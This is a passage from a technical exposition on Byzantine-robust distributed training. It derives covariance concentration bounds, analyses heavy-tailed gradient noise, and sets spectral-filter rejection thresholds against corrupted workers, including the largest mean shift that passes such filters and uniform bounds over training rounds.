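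‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≤ √(2M²‖Σ‖·log(2d/p)/n) + 2M²·log(2d/p)/(3n).

The effective rank also enters this formula, along with a factor of log d, because M² is at least the average squared length tr Σ. If no honest deviation is longer than √(2d)·σ, which is 1.4 times the typical length, the limit for 20 parameters is 4.1σ² at 99 per cent confidence. This is close to the limit from the covering argument, but it doesn't require normal noise. With a million parameters the inequality is much weaker, because the logarithm is 19 and multiplies the dominant term.

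### Sub-exponential noise

The covariance is built from squares, and squaring makes tails heavier. If the noise X satisfies |X| > t with probability at most 2·exp(−t²/K²), then X² > t with probability at most 2·exp(−t/K²), because X² exceeds t only when |X| exceeds √t. Squares of sub-Gaussian noise are therefore sub-exponential, and Bernstein's inequality still applies. If X is itself only sub-exponential, the same substitution gives a bound of 2·exp(−√t/K). With a tail this heavy, the mean of exp(λX²) can be infinite for every positive λ, so the standard proofs of concentration inequalities, which need that mean to be finite, no longer work.

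The covering argument makes this worse because it requires tiny failure probabilities. At a failure probability of 10⁻²¹ per direction, the square of a normal variable stays below about 92σ², while the limit for a two-sided exponential variable with the same variance is about 1,180σ². With 180 workers, a single value at the limit adds 0.5σ² to the sample variance in the normal case and 6.5σ² in the exponential case.

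Su and Xu prove a bound for this type of noise. If A has d rows and n independent columns, each with mean zero and sub-exponential in every direction, then

‖A‖ ≤ c·(σ√n + σφ(d + log(1/δ)) + αφ²(d + log(1/δ))), where φ(x) = √x·log^(3/2)(x),

except with probability δ. Here c is a constant and α measures how heavy the tails are, with α = 0 for sub-Gaussian noise. To replace the missing exponential average, the proof cuts the range of X² into segments that grow geometrically. Within a segment the variable is bounded, so an ordinary inequality for bounded variables applies, and the union bound puts the segments back together. The rest is the covering argument over 9^d directions.

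Su and Xu need the failure probability to be as small as exp(−d) because their training guarantee must hold at all model parameters at once. The table compares the results at that probability, leaving out constants and logarithms and setting σ = α = 1. The last two columns give how many honest gradients suffice to keep the top eigenvalue at a constant level.

| Inequality | Order of ‖A‖ | Order of the top eigenvalue | Gradients needed, in general | For d = 20 |
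|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Xu | √n + d | 1 + d²/n | d² | 400 |
| Adamczak and colleagues | √(nd) + d | d + d²/n | no number is enough | none |
| Matrix Bernstein type | √n + d^(3/2) | 1 + d³/n | d³ | 8,000 |

The term d in Su and Xu's bound is unavoidable at this failure probability. A single entry of an exponential column exceeds d with probability e^(−d), and when it does, ‖A‖ is at least d.

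The logarithms matter more than the table suggests. With them, the term d becomes d·log³d, and the number of gradients needed becomes d²·log⁶d. For 20 parameters, this is about 289,000 gradients, compared with 400 without the logarithms and 8,000 for the matrix Bernstein type. If all constants equal 1, Su and Xu's inequality needs fewer gradients than the matrix Bernstein type only above roughly 24 million parameters. The inequality establishes how the error scales with dimension, but a server with 200 workers could not use it to set a threshold.

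For a single round at fixed parameters, the failure probability can be larger. At exp(−√d), the older inequality of Adamczak and colleagues gives a bound of order √n + √d, the same as for normal noise. It assumes that n is at most e^√d, which is no restriction for a million parameters but allows only 87 workers for 20 parameters. In high dimensions, then, sub-exponential tails increase the bound for any one round by only a constant factor. The large increase comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for all parameter values at once.

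### Bounded variance alone

If the server can assume only that honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, a single honest gradient can push the sample variance far above σ². Suppose each honest worker usually sends the true gradient, but with probability 1 in 18,000 adds an error of size σ√(18,000d), with a random sign, to one of the d parameters, chosen at random. This noise has variance σ² in every direction. In about one round in a hundred, one of the 180 honest workers makes such an error, and the sample variance along the affected parameter rises to about 100dσ². For 20 parameters, that is 2,000σ².

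No valid limit at 99 per cent confidence can be much lower than this. Nor does the limit need to be higher, because the top eigenvalue is at most the trace of Σ̂, which averages dσ² and, by Markov's inequality, is below 100dσ² with 99 per cent probability. A filter that had to accept every honest sample would need a threshold of about 2,000σ², and a corrupted group could do a great deal of harm without exceeding it.

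But almost all the variance in this example comes from one gradient, and the other 179 have none. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant turned this observation into a general lemma in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). Choose a small fraction a of the honest gradients to give up. Except with probability exp(−a²n/16), some subset of at least (1 − a)n honest gradients has a top eigenvalue of at most

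(4σ²/a)·(1 + d/((1 − a)n)).

The proof resembles a technique for thinning out large graphs. It goes through the gradients one at a time and adds a gradient to the subset only if the sum of outer products stays safely below a ceiling in every direction. The ceiling rises a little at each step. To show that a fresh gradient usually meets this condition, the proof applies Markov's inequality to a single number that measures how close the sum would come to the ceiling, which requires only bounded variance. The proof therefore needs neither the list of directions nor light tails.

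The server never has to find the subset, because a proof can count the honest gradients outside it as corrupted. If 20 of 200 workers are corrupted and the subset leaves out a tenth of the honest gradients, the filter has to tolerate 38 gradients counted as corrupted instead of 20.

For a = 0.1 and 20 parameters, the lemma's limit is 45σ². However, its failure probability is as high as 89 per cent with 180 honest workers and falls to 1 per cent only with about 7,400. The lemma was meant for large datasets, where each example contributes its own gradient.

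A cruder argument gives a usable limit for 200 workers. By Markov's inequality, the squared length of an honest deviation exceeds 20dσ² with probability at most 1/20. On average, no more than 9 of the 180 honest deviations are that long, and the chance of more than 18 is about 0.2 per cent. The remaining gradients have bounded length, so matrix Bernstein applies to them. For 20 parameters, excluding at most a tenth of the honest workers lowers the limit from 2,000σ² to 22σ², with a total failure probability of about 1.2 per cent.

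The next table collects the limits on the top eigenvalue for the running example, all at roughly 99 per cent confidence.

| Honest noise | Method | 20 parameters | A million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | exact constants | 2.4σ² | 5,740σ² |
| Normal | covering argument | 4.2σ² | 49,000σ² |
| Length at most √(2d)·σ | matrix Bernstein | 4.1σ² | 142,000σ² |
| Bounded variance, all 180 gradients | Markov | 2,000σ² | 100,000,000σ² |
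| Bounded variance, at least 162 of 180 | length limit and matrix Bernstein | 22σ² | 1,600,000σ² |

More recent error bounds for heavy-tailed noise nearly match those for normal noise, but they require a different estimate of the covariance. In 2022, Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy, and independently Oliveira and Rico, analyzed estimators that trim the largest squared values in each direction before averaging. If the fourth moment along every direction is at most a constant times the square of the variance, the error is of order ‖Σ‖·(√(r/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n)), as for normal noise, with the effective rank r in place of the dimension. When only four moments are bounded, corrupting a fraction ε of the gradients adds a term of order √ε·‖Σ‖.

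These guarantees do not apply to the plain sample covariance that a spectral filter computes. The estimators they cover have to fit all directions at once, which is hard to do quickly in high dimensions. The guarantees still show that heavy tails are mainly a problem for the sample covariance, and that the underlying covariance is about as easy to estimate as it is with light tails.

### What real gradient noise looks like

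Researchers still disagree about the tails of gradient noise. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, describe the question as open and cite work from 2023 and 2024 on both sides. Much of the disagreement comes from what the early studies counted as noise.

*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes variation across the entries of a single gradient from variation in one parameter's entry between batches of data. The entries of a single gradient can look heavy-tailed just because some parameters have much larger variances than others, even if the noise in each parameter is normal. A filter compares workers that compute the same gradient on different data, so only the variation between batches matters for filtering.

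To measure both, Xie and colleagues held the parameters of LeNet, a small image classifier, fixed and computed gradients for 5,000 batches of 100 images. Across parameters, the entries fitted a power law in 61 to 82 per cent of the gradients. Across batches, almost no parameter fitted a power law, and 57 to 67 per cent passed a test for normality. Larger batches raised the pass rate, as the central limit theorem predicts. For this network, the result is much stronger evidence against power-law tails than for normal ones. At the significance level they used, about 95 per cent of the parameters should pass if the noise were normal, and the rate stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000.

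By contrast, *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that the noise between batches had heavier tails than a normal distribution in nanoGPT, a small language model with about 124 million parameters, trained on web text. The paper plots a separate histogram for each randomly sampled coordinate at the start of training, so mixing parameters of different variance cannot explain the result. Such plots do not establish whether the tails are exponential, lognormal or heavier. The noise also grew in proportion to the gradient, both at the start and after 4,000 steps, so a value of σ² measured at one point in training would be wrong at another.

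Tong and colleagues study an intermediate class of noise whose chance of exceeding t shrinks like exp(−c·(log t)^β) for some β > 1, as lognormal noise does. The tails are heavier than sub-exponential ones, so Su and Xu's inequality does not apply, but all moments are finite, so the variance bounds above do. Tong and colleagues were motivated partly by other researchers' finding that gradients passed back between layers have roughly lognormal magnitudes, though these gradients are different from the noise between batches.

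A finite dataset with fixed parameters can produce only finitely many gradients, so the noise is bounded and no tail can be truly heavy. However, the bound may be too large to be useful. If one example in 50,000 has a gradient hundreds of times longer than the rest, the noise is formally sub-Gaussian, but with an enormous constant K. Finiteness still helps the server, because the infinite-variance models that some of the heavy-tail literature allows cannot be literally true of a finite dataset, so a limit based on bounded variance always applies for some value of σ².

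There is less evidence on the effective rank. For the same small networks, Xie and colleagues found that the kth largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance is roughly λ₁/k^s, where λ₁ is the largest. The exponent s was between 1.26 and 1.43 for LeNet and about 0.87 for a network with two fully connected layers. If this power law held over the entire spectrum, the effective rank would be the sum of 1/k^s over all k. For LeNet, with 62,006 parameters, the sum is about 3 to 4. With an exponent of 0.865, close to that of the second network, it would be about 41 for a million parameters and 115 for a billion. These are extrapolations from fitted curves, and some of the largest eigenvalues, which affect the effective rank most, deviated slightly from the fit.

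*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses a related measure for transformers. It takes the gradients of 200 examples, scales the eigenvalues of their inner product matrix to sum to 1, and computes the exponential of their entropy. The result is at least the matrix's trace divided by its top eigenvalue, so a low value would imply a low effective rank. It cannot exceed 200, whatever the size of the model. With 200 examples, it is possible to distinguish an effective rank of 4 from one of 150, but not one of 10,000 from one of a million. There appear to be no direct measurements of the trace divided by the top eigenvalue for large language models.

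The evidence favours a bound that uses the effective rank and assumes only bounded variance. The limits below are for a million parameters and 180 honest workers, and are given as multiples of the top variance ‖Σ‖.

| Effective rank | Normal noise, all 180 gradients | Bounded variance, at least 162 of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 41 | 2.9 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,740 | 1,600,000 |

If the effective rank is 4, dropping the assumption of normal noise raises the limit about sixfold. Assuming equal variance in all million directions raises it about 3,000-fold for normal noise and more than 100,000-fold under bounded variance. The dispute over tails therefore matters less to a filter than the number of directions that carry the noise, which nobody has yet measured well for large models.

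## Turning the covariance bound into a rejection threshold

The bound on honest covariance limits how far the honest average can move when some honest gradients are missing. It also sets the variance above which a spectral filter starts removing vectors. This threshold has to be higher than the bound itself, by a factor of a little over two when a tenth of the workers are corrupted, and a higher threshold lets more corruption through.

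### Stability

Honest gradients go missing because the adversary replaces some and the filter removes others by mistake. A set of honest gradients is stable if no small loss of this kind changes its mean or covariance much. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, call a finite set (ε, δ)-stable with respect to a mean μ and a variance σ² if every subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the set satisfies

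‖mean(S′) − μ‖ ≤ σδ and ‖cov(S′) − σ²I‖ ≤ σ²δ²/ε.

Here cov(S′) is the covariance of S′ around μ, and I is the identity matrix, which corresponds to variance 1 in every direction. A smaller δ makes the condition stricter.

Stability is a property of the particular vectors, not of the distribution they came from. Concentration bounds show that honest gradients are stable with high probability. Given stability, the proof that the filter works uses no probability.

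An upper limit λ on the honest variance in every direction is enough to establish stability. Suppose the honest set loses a fraction ε of its members, and the mean of the rest moves by s along some direction. By the identity that links a shifted mean to the variance, the separation between the lost gradients and the rest accounts for a variance of s²(1 − ε)/ε. This cannot exceed λ, so

s ≤ √(λε/(1 − ε)).

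For ε = 0.1, the bound is a third of √λ. With 20 parameters and normal noise, λ is 2.4σ², so losing any 18 of the 180 honest workers moves their average by at most 0.52σ. The variance of the remaining 162 can be at most 11 per cent higher, because removing workers takes terms out of the sum of squares and reduces the divisor from 180 to 162.

If λ replaces σ² in the definition, the honest set is stable with δ equal to √(ε/(1 − ε)) plus the sampling error divided by √λ. Since δ²/ε is then greater than 1, the definition puts no lower limit on the variance. Honest gradients might not vary at all in some directions.

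With heavy tails, a few extreme gradients can prevent the full honest set from being stable. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a large part of it is stable anyway. If the noise has covariance Σ with effective rank r, then with probability at least 1 − τ all but a small fraction of the n honest gradients form a stable set, where δ is of order

√(r·log r/n) + √ε + √(log(1/τ)/n).

The proof leaves out a fraction of the gradients of order ε + log(1/τ)/n and counts them as corrupted. Ignoring constants, for n = 180 workers, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the last two terms of the bound, √ε and √(log(1/τ)/n), are 0.32 and 0.16. The first term, √(r log r/n), is 0.18 for an effective rank r of 4, 0.92 for 41 and 277 for a million.

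### One pass of the filter

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) spells out the filter for federated learning, where workers keep their data and send only model updates. Every vector x_i starts with weight 1/m, and the server repeats four steps.

1. Compute the weighted mean μ_w and the weighted covariance of the vectors.
2. Find the top eigenvalue Λ of this covariance and the direction v in which it occurs. If Λ is at or below the threshold, stop and return μ_w.
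3. Give each vector the score τ_i = ⟨x_i − μ_w, v⟩², its squared distance from the mean along v.
4. Multiply each weight by 1 − τ_i/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score.

The vector with the highest score loses all its weight, so the loop ends after at most m passes.

In a one-parameter example, the 180 honest values have variance σ² and the 20 corrupted values all lie 10σ above the honest mean, which makes the overall mean σ too high. The corrupted values are 9σ from the overall mean and score 81σ², while honest values score 2σ² on average. One pass removes all of the corrupted weight and 2.5 per cent of the honest weight, equivalent to between four and five workers. Honest workers on the side away from the corrupted values lose slightly more weight than the others, so the new mean is still 0.03σ too high if the noise is normal.

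The server can instead remove each vector with probability τ_i/τ_max rather than reduce its weight. The expected loss of weight is the same, but the guarantee then depends on chance. Reducing weights is safer against the adversary that Su and Xu assume, who knows the server's random bits and could predict which vectors will remain.

### Why the threshold must exceed the honest limit

If the honest variance can't exceed λ, any larger variance must come partly from corruption. But a filter that starts removing vectors at λ could do more harm than good.

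Suppose the corrupted values in the example lie only 3σ from the honest mean. The total variance is 1.71σ², well above the honest σ², so some values must be corrupted. But the honest workers contribute 0.98σ² of the total and the corrupted ones 0.73σ². Each group loses weight in proportion to its contribution, so a pass would remove more honest weight than corrupted weight. The two losses are equal when the corrupted values lie 3.5σ away and the total variance is about 2σ².

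The general proof uses the same accounting. Let W_H and W_C be the total weights of the honest and corrupted vectors, which start at 1 − ε and ε. Let a and b be their shares of the remaining weight, so a + b = 1. Let s² be the weighted variance of the honest vectors along v, and let D be the distance between the two groups' weighted means along v.

1. The top eigenvalue Λ is at least a·s² + ab·D², and any scatter among the corrupted vectors adds to it. The honest vectors contribute A = a·s² + ab²·D².
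2. Since ab·D² is at most Λ − a·s², A is at most a²s² + bΛ.
3. Honest vectors lose less weight than corrupted ones if A < Λ/2. This holds whenever Λ > 2a²s²/(a − b).
4. No weight ever rises above 1/m, so W_H·s² is at most (1 − ε)λ. The condition in step 3 therefore holds whenever Λ > 2(1 − ε)λ/(W_H − W_C).
5. At the start, W_H − W_C is 1 − 2ε. Each pass takes more from the corrupted vectors than from the honest ones, so the difference only grows.

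A threshold of kλ is therefore safe at every pass if

k ≥ 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The formula has a factor of 2 because the corrupted vectors must supply more than half of the variance. The rest of the formula accounts for the corrupted vectors pulling the mean towards themselves, which raises the honest vectors' scores. The smallest safe k is 2.25 for ε = 0.1, 3.5 for ε = 0.3 and 11 for ε = 0.45, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

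The honest vectors lose at most ε of the total weight, equivalent to 20 workers in the example. By the time they had lost that much, the corrupted vectors would have no weight left, so the remaining variance would be at most half the threshold and the filter would stop.

### The bias when the filter stops

Once Λ is at most kλ, the filter's output can still differ from the honest average for two reasons. One is that the remaining corrupted vectors shift the weighted mean away from the weighted honest mean by b·D. Since ab·D² is at most kλ, this shift is at most √(kλb/a).

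The honest vectors have also lost some weight, and their own mean may have moved. If they lost a total weight of q, the stability argument limits this movement to √(λq/(1 − ε − q)). The corrupted vectors lost at least q as well, so b/a is at most (ε − q)/(1 − ε − q). Adding the two effects and choosing the worst q gives

bias ≤ √λ·√((k + 1)ε/(1 − 2ε)).

The bias is therefore of order √ε times the honest standard deviation, and it depends on the number of parameters only through λ. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.64√λ with k = 2.25 and 1.12√λ with k = 9.

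General stability-based theorems usually require ε to be smaller than some constant. *Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (2023), for example, states its version for 4 per cent corruption. The direct calculation works for any ε below one half, but its guarantee becomes very weak as ε approaches one half.

### The constants in use

Published thresholds use larger multiples than 2.25. Su and Xu use a version of a filter by Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant that starts removing vectors when the sum of the weighted scores exceeds 8mσ², where σ² is the limit on the honest sample covariance. All weights start at 1 instead of 1/m, so the threshold is 8 times the honest limit.

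Their filter instead scores each vector by comparing it with a weighted average of the received vectors, using the weights that bring the two closest together. In the example, no weight may exceed about 1/168, so each average includes at least 169 vectors. Only 20 vectors are corrupted, so most of those in any average are honest, and the corrupted vectors cannot serve as one another's centre.

The 8 is the product of 2 and 4. The 2 comes from the variance bound. The proof needs a bound on the variance of the honest vectors that remain after the corruption, and Su and Xu use 2σ², although 4σ²/3 would be enough because they assume that at most a quarter of the workers are corrupted. The factor 4 ensures that honest workers account for at most a share (1 − ε)/4 of all the weight lost, or 22.5 per cent in the example, instead of just under half. The filter therefore deletes at most 11 of the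 180 honest workers. With the exact factor 1/(1 − ε) in place of 2, the same argument allows 4.4 instead of 8 when ε = 0.1.

Choudhary and colleagues describe a generic filter whose threshold is k times the honest sample's top eigenvalue. They set k above √20 (about 4.5) and at most 9, citing earlier work for this range. Their loop stops after at most 2εm passes, which is 40 for the 200 workers. In the first pass of the filter analyzed above, honest workers account for at most 46 per cent of the loss when k = 2.25, 28 per cent when k = √20 and 19 per cent when k = 9. Larger multiples protect honest workers better but let more corruption through.

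The threshold of Zhu and colleagues combines the multiple with a bound on the honest covariance:

[2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)²]·[1 + d·log(d/p)/(mε)]·σ²,

where σ² is the true variance limit and p the chance of failure. The first bracket is 2.8 for ε = 0.1. The second allows for the sample covariance exceeding the true one when the noise has only bounded variance. At 99 per cent confidence, the threshold is 24σ² for 20 parameters and 2.6 million σ² for a million. Almost all of the latter comes from the second bracket, so replacing 2.8 by 2.25 would barely matter.

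The constants in a proof can greatly overstate a filter's error. Followed line by line, Su and Xu's proof limits the bias to about 72 honest standard deviations for ε = 0.1, whereas the limit for the simpler filter with k = 8 is 1.06. Their proof establishes the correct dependence on ε, but its bound is of little use for predicting the server's error.

### The largest shift that passes

An adversary who knows the threshold can choose corrupted vectors that keep the variance just below it. The filter then accepts all 200 vectors. As before, the corrupted vectors are hardest to detect when the adversary places them all at a single point.

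If the honest variance along this direction is σ² and the threshold is kσ², the total variance (1 − ε)σ² + δ²(1 − ε)/ε has to stay at or below kσ². Here δ is again the shift in the mean, as in the original derivation. Solving for it gives

δ = σ·√(ε(k − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.1, the largest undetected shift is 0.95σ with k = 9, 0.63σ with k = √20 and 0.41σ with k = 2.42. The threshold k = 2.42 is the limit for honest gradients with 20 parameters and normal noise, used without multiplying it by any factor.

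The values for 9 and √20 assume so many workers that the honest sample variance never rises noticeably above σ². With only 180 honest workers, the multiple has to apply to the honest limit, which is 2.42σ² for 20 parameters and 5,740σ² for a million. The table gives the shift the adversary can achieve and the proof's limit on the bias. All figures assume normal noise.

| Multiple of the honest limit | Achievable shift, 20 parameters | Proven limit, 20 parameters | Achievable shift, a million | Proven limit, a million |
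|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41σ | none | 25σ | none |
| 2.25 | 0.71σ | 0.99σ | 38σ | 48σ |
| √20 | 1.05σ | 1.29σ | 53σ | 63σ |
| 9 | 1.52σ | 1.74σ | 76σ | 85σ |

The proven limits are at most 40 per cent above what this simple attack achieves, so a better proof could not improve them much. Lowering the threshold could improve them more, but below 2.25 the proof no longer guarantees that removal helps.

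With 20 parameters, the spectral filter has little or no advantage over a distance cut-off. The distance cut-off admitted a shift of 0.8σ, less than the spectral filter admits with k = √20 or k = 9, although the cut-off needs a known centre and the filter does not. With a million parameters, the distance cut-off admits a shift of 100σ, about twice as much as the spectral filter with k = √20.

Under bounded variance alone, Zhu and colleagues' threshold allows a shift of 1.6σ with 20 parameters and 537σ with a million. The distance rule, which had to accept every honest worker, allowed 60σ and 13,400σ. If it may reject up to 18 honest workers, a cut-off of σ√(20d) is enough, and the shifts fall to 2σ and 447σ, not counting any bias from losing those workers. Most of the improvement over the original distance rule therefore comes from allowing a few honest workers to be rejected, rather than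 from using the covariance.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the filter on two sets of small images, with 100 workers of which 20 were malicious. It performed well under every attack they tried, whereas Krum, the trimmed mean and the other existing rules they compared each failed under at least one. They filtered the parameters in blocks of 1,000 and chose the variance bound themselves, 10⁻⁵ for most attacks and 10⁻⁴ for one, so the results support the filtering procedure more than any particular formula for the threshold.

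### Fewer workers than parameters

Papers on spectral filters often call their bias bounds dimension-independent. The bound is a factor of order √ε times √‖Σ‖, and the factor does not depend on d. However, Σ is the covariance of the honest sample, and Choudhary and colleagues note that its top eigenvalue may depend on d. With noise of equal variance in every direction and far fewer workers than parameters, the eigenvalue is close to σ²d/n, where n is the number of honest workers. The shift that passes the filter is then about

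√(kε/(1 − ε))·σ√(d/n).

The last part, σ√(d/n), is the typical honest sampling error. For k = √20 and ε = 0.1, the factor in front is 0.7, so the sampling error of 75σ becomes a shift of 53σ.

The filter thus keeps the norm of the bias no larger than that of the sampling error, however many parameters there are. But as with the distance rule, the adversary can concentrate its shift in one direction, where the sampling error is only about 0.07σ, and repeat it in every round.

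More workers reduce both quantities. With ten million workers, a million of them corrupted, the filter with k = √20 admits 0.9σ for a million parameters. The distance rule still admits 100σ, because the length of an honest gradient does not depend on the number of workers. Coordinate-wise and geometric medians have the same weakness, since their worst-case error under a spectral-norm bound is at least of order σ√(εd), according to Zhu and colleagues. Ten million contributions are plausible when each comes from one training example, but not when each comes from a separate machine.

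With few workers, the spectral filter can admit a larger shift than the distance rule. When parameters far outnumber workers, the filter's admitted shift is about √(k/f)/(1 − ε) times the distance rule's, where f is the number of corrupted workers. For k = √20 and ε = 0.1, the filter does better only if f is at least 6. With 20 workers, 2 of them corrupted, and a million parameters, the filter admits a shift of 167σ, compared with 100σ for the distance rule. Two corrupted vectors are too few to stand out as a group because every honest vector also adds a large variance along its own direction.

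A low effective rank largely removes the problem. If the million-parameter model has an effective rank of 4 and a top variance of σ², the honest limit is only 1.9σ². With k = √20, the filter then admits a shift of 0.9σ. A distance threshold also improves, because honest gradients become much shorter. For normal noise around a known centre, it admits a shift of about 0.6σ. The spectral filter is worth the extra computation mainly when the noise occupies many directions and many workers are corrupted.

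The error bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues separates these effects. For any algorithm based on stability, the distance from the true gradient is of order

√(tr Σ·log r/n) + √(ε‖Σ‖) + √(‖Σ‖·log(1/τ)/n),

where Σ is now the true covariance. The adversary's fraction ε appears only in the middle term, which is independent of dimension if ‖Σ‖ is. The first term is the sampling error multiplied by √log r.

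Averaging the gradients in random groups before filtering removes the factor √log r from the bound. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, 200 workers would form 44 groups at 99 per cent confidence. As many as 20 groups could contain a corrupted worker, so nearly half of the filter's inputs could be corrupted. In their experiments, the grouped versions performed worse than the plain filter.

### A sharper filter for normal noise

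The formula for the admitted shift contains k − 1 + ε, so the shift is of order √ε if k is 2 or more. A threshold only slightly above the honest variance would make the shift much smaller, but the server would then need accurate lower and upper bounds on the honest variance.

*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) gives the general relationship between stability and bias. For honest variance 1 and a small ε, an output whose top eigenvalue is Λ has an error of order

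δ + √(ε·max(Λ − 1, 0)).

The filter can bring Λ down to 1 plus a constant times δ²/ε, which makes the error of order δ. If only an upper bound on the variance is known, δ is at least of order √ε, and the threshold is a multiple of the honest variance. For normal noise with known covariance, δ can be as small as ε√log(1/ε), and the threshold falls to 1 + c·ε·log(1/ε) for some constant c.

Normal noise permits this because its most extreme values contribute little variance. The most extreme tenth of values contributes 0.44σ² to the total, and the most extreme hundredth contributes 0.08σ². With enough workers, removing any small group of honest ones therefore leaves the variance of the rest close to σ² in every direction.

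The University of Washington notes use this lower limit to bound the corrupted vectors' influence. The variance contributed by the corrupted vectors equals the total minus the honest contribution. Since the honest contribution is at least 1 − c·ε·log(1/ε), the corrupted vectors can account only for the small excess above that amount, so they can shift the mean less. Without the lower limit, they could account for the entire total.

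The removal step also has to change. At a threshold of 1.2σ², honest workers account for most of the variance, so filtering with ordinary scores would remove more weight from them than from the corrupted workers. The sharper filter gives nonzero scores only to the most extreme vectors, roughly a fraction ε of the total. Gaussian noise limits how much honest workers can contribute to these scores.

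The table shows how the order of the bias depends on what the server knows, ignoring constants and sampling error. The middle row comes from a theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues for noise with equal, known variance in every direction. "Four bounded moments" means that the average fourth power of the noise in any direction is at most a constant times the square of the variance in that direction.

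| Knowledge of the honest noise | Order of the bias | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the variance | √ε | 0.32σ | 0.10σ |
| Known covariance, four bounded moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.18σ | 0.03σ |
| Known covariance, normal noise | ε·√log(1/ε) | 0.15σ | 0.02σ |

For normal noise, no method can achieve an error of lower order than ε. The Tukey median, which generalizes the median to many dimensions, reaches this order, but the best known algorithms for computing it take time exponential in the dimension d. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite computational hardness results suggesting that no efficient method can do better than √ε without some assumption about the covariance.

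According to the University of Washington notes, the sharper guarantee needs on the order of d/(ε²·log(1/ε)) workers. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is about 870 workers for 20 parameters and 43 million for a million parameters. With 180 honest workers and a million parameters, the sample covariance is far from the true one, so knowing the true covariance is not enough to obtain the guarantee.

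The filter is sensitive to small errors in the assumed covariance. Suppose ε is 0.01, there are many workers, and the threshold is (1 + ε·log(1/ε))σ² ≈ 1.046σ², where σ² is the assumed variance. If σ² is correct, the adversary can shift the mean by 0.024σ without being detected. If the honest variance is actually 20 per cent lower, the undetected shift roughly doubles to 0.05σ. If it is 20 per cent higher, the variance of the honest gradients exceeds the threshold on its own, and the filter removes honest workers in every round. Errors of this size are likely if the noise changes during training, as it did in nanoGPT.

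Estimating the covariance from corrupted gradients leads to the same difficulty. The filter treats the outer product of each gradient with itself as a data point, and requires the covariance of those products. For d parameters, this is a d² × d² matrix, with 160,000 entries when d is 20 and 10²⁴ when d is a million, and it depends on the unknown covariance of the gradients. *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (2025) handles this dependence by first estimating the covariance accurately in spectral norm, and then using that estimate to set up a filter for the more demanding Frobenius norm, which combines the squared errors of all entries.

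## Keeping the threshold valid over many training rounds

The filter's thresholds rely on bounds that hold for a single round, with parameters fixed before the data is drawn. In training, only the initial parameters meet this condition. After the first step, the parameters depend on the honest workers' data and on whatever the corrupted workers have sent.

### How training breaks independence

If a bound holds with 99 per cent confidence at a fixed value of the model's parameters θ, one dataset in a hundred violates it there. Other datasets may violate it at other values of θ, so every dataset may violate it somewhere. Training uses the data to choose the next θ, so it may reach a value at which that same data violates the bound.

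When workers reuse their data across rounds, the current θ depends on all of it. Given θ, the honest gradients are no longer independent, so the concentration bounds don't apply. Corrupted workers can make this worse because they know the honest data and can shift the aggregate a little in every round, which lets them steer θ towards a point where honest gradients vary unusually.

Su and Xu find this gap in a 2018 analysis of robust gradient descent by Prasad and colleagues. The analysis needs accurate gradients at all parameters but proves accuracy only at one given θ.

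### Fresh data in every round

One remedy is to draw new examples for each round, as ByzantineSGD assumes. New examples are independent of the current θ, so the single-round bound applies whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chances of failure add up over the rounds, so for 99 per cent confidence over 10,000 rounds, each round may fail with probability at most one in a million.

The table shows what this does to the limit on the honest top eigenvalue, for 180 honest workers and 20 parameters.

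| Honest noise | One round | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.4σ² | 3.0σ² |
| Bounded variance, all 180 gradients | 2,000σ² | 20,000,000σ² |
| Bounded variance, at least 162 of 180 | 22σ² | 75σ² |

For normal noise and a million parameters, the limit rises only from 5,740σ² to 5,765σ². The union bound over rounds therefore raises the threshold very little, except where the server relies on Markov's inequality and must keep every honest worker.

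Using fresh data in every round can require a lot of data. If each of 200 workers averages gradients over 100 new examples per round, 10,000 rounds use 200 million examples. Training that goes through its data only once meets the condition automatically, but many systems have a fixed dataset, for example because training runs much faster than new data arrive.

Dividing each worker's fixed dataset into portions and using one per round does not restore independence against Su and Xu's adversary. The adversary knows all the examples in advance, so it can steer θ towards a point that is bad for a portion the workers have not used yet.

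### A net over the parameters

The other remedy is a uniform bound, which holds for every θ simultaneously, so it applies regardless of how training or the adversary arrived at a particular θ.

Let N now be the total number of training examples, divided evenly among m workers, of which q are corrupted. The population risk F is the expected loss on unlimited data, and θ* is the point where it is lowest. Su and Xu make four assumptions:

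- F is strongly convex: its curvature is at least ℓ > 0 in every direction, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L.
- At θ*, the gradient of a single example is sub-exponential.
- The gradient of a single example changes at a rate of at most L′ as θ moves.
- The change in an example's gradient noise between θ* and θ, divided by the distance between them, is also sub-exponential.

The proof bounds the covariance of the honest gradients in four steps.

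1. Bound it at θ*. This point does not depend on the sample, so an ordinary matrix inequality applies.
2. At any other fixed θ, bound how much the workers' noise has changed since θ*, relative to the distance. This step uses Su and Xu's own matrix inequality.
3. Choose a finite set of points, called a net, such that every θ within distance r of θ* lies within √(m/N)/(L + L′) of one of them. The logarithm of the number of points is at most d·log(1 + 2r√(N/m)(L + L′)). Extend step 2 to all of them by the union bound.
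4. Move from any θ to the nearest point of the net. The noise of one worker changes by at most √(m/N), which is about the size it has along a single direction anyway.

The rate L′ enters only through the logarithm, so it can be very large without doing much damage.

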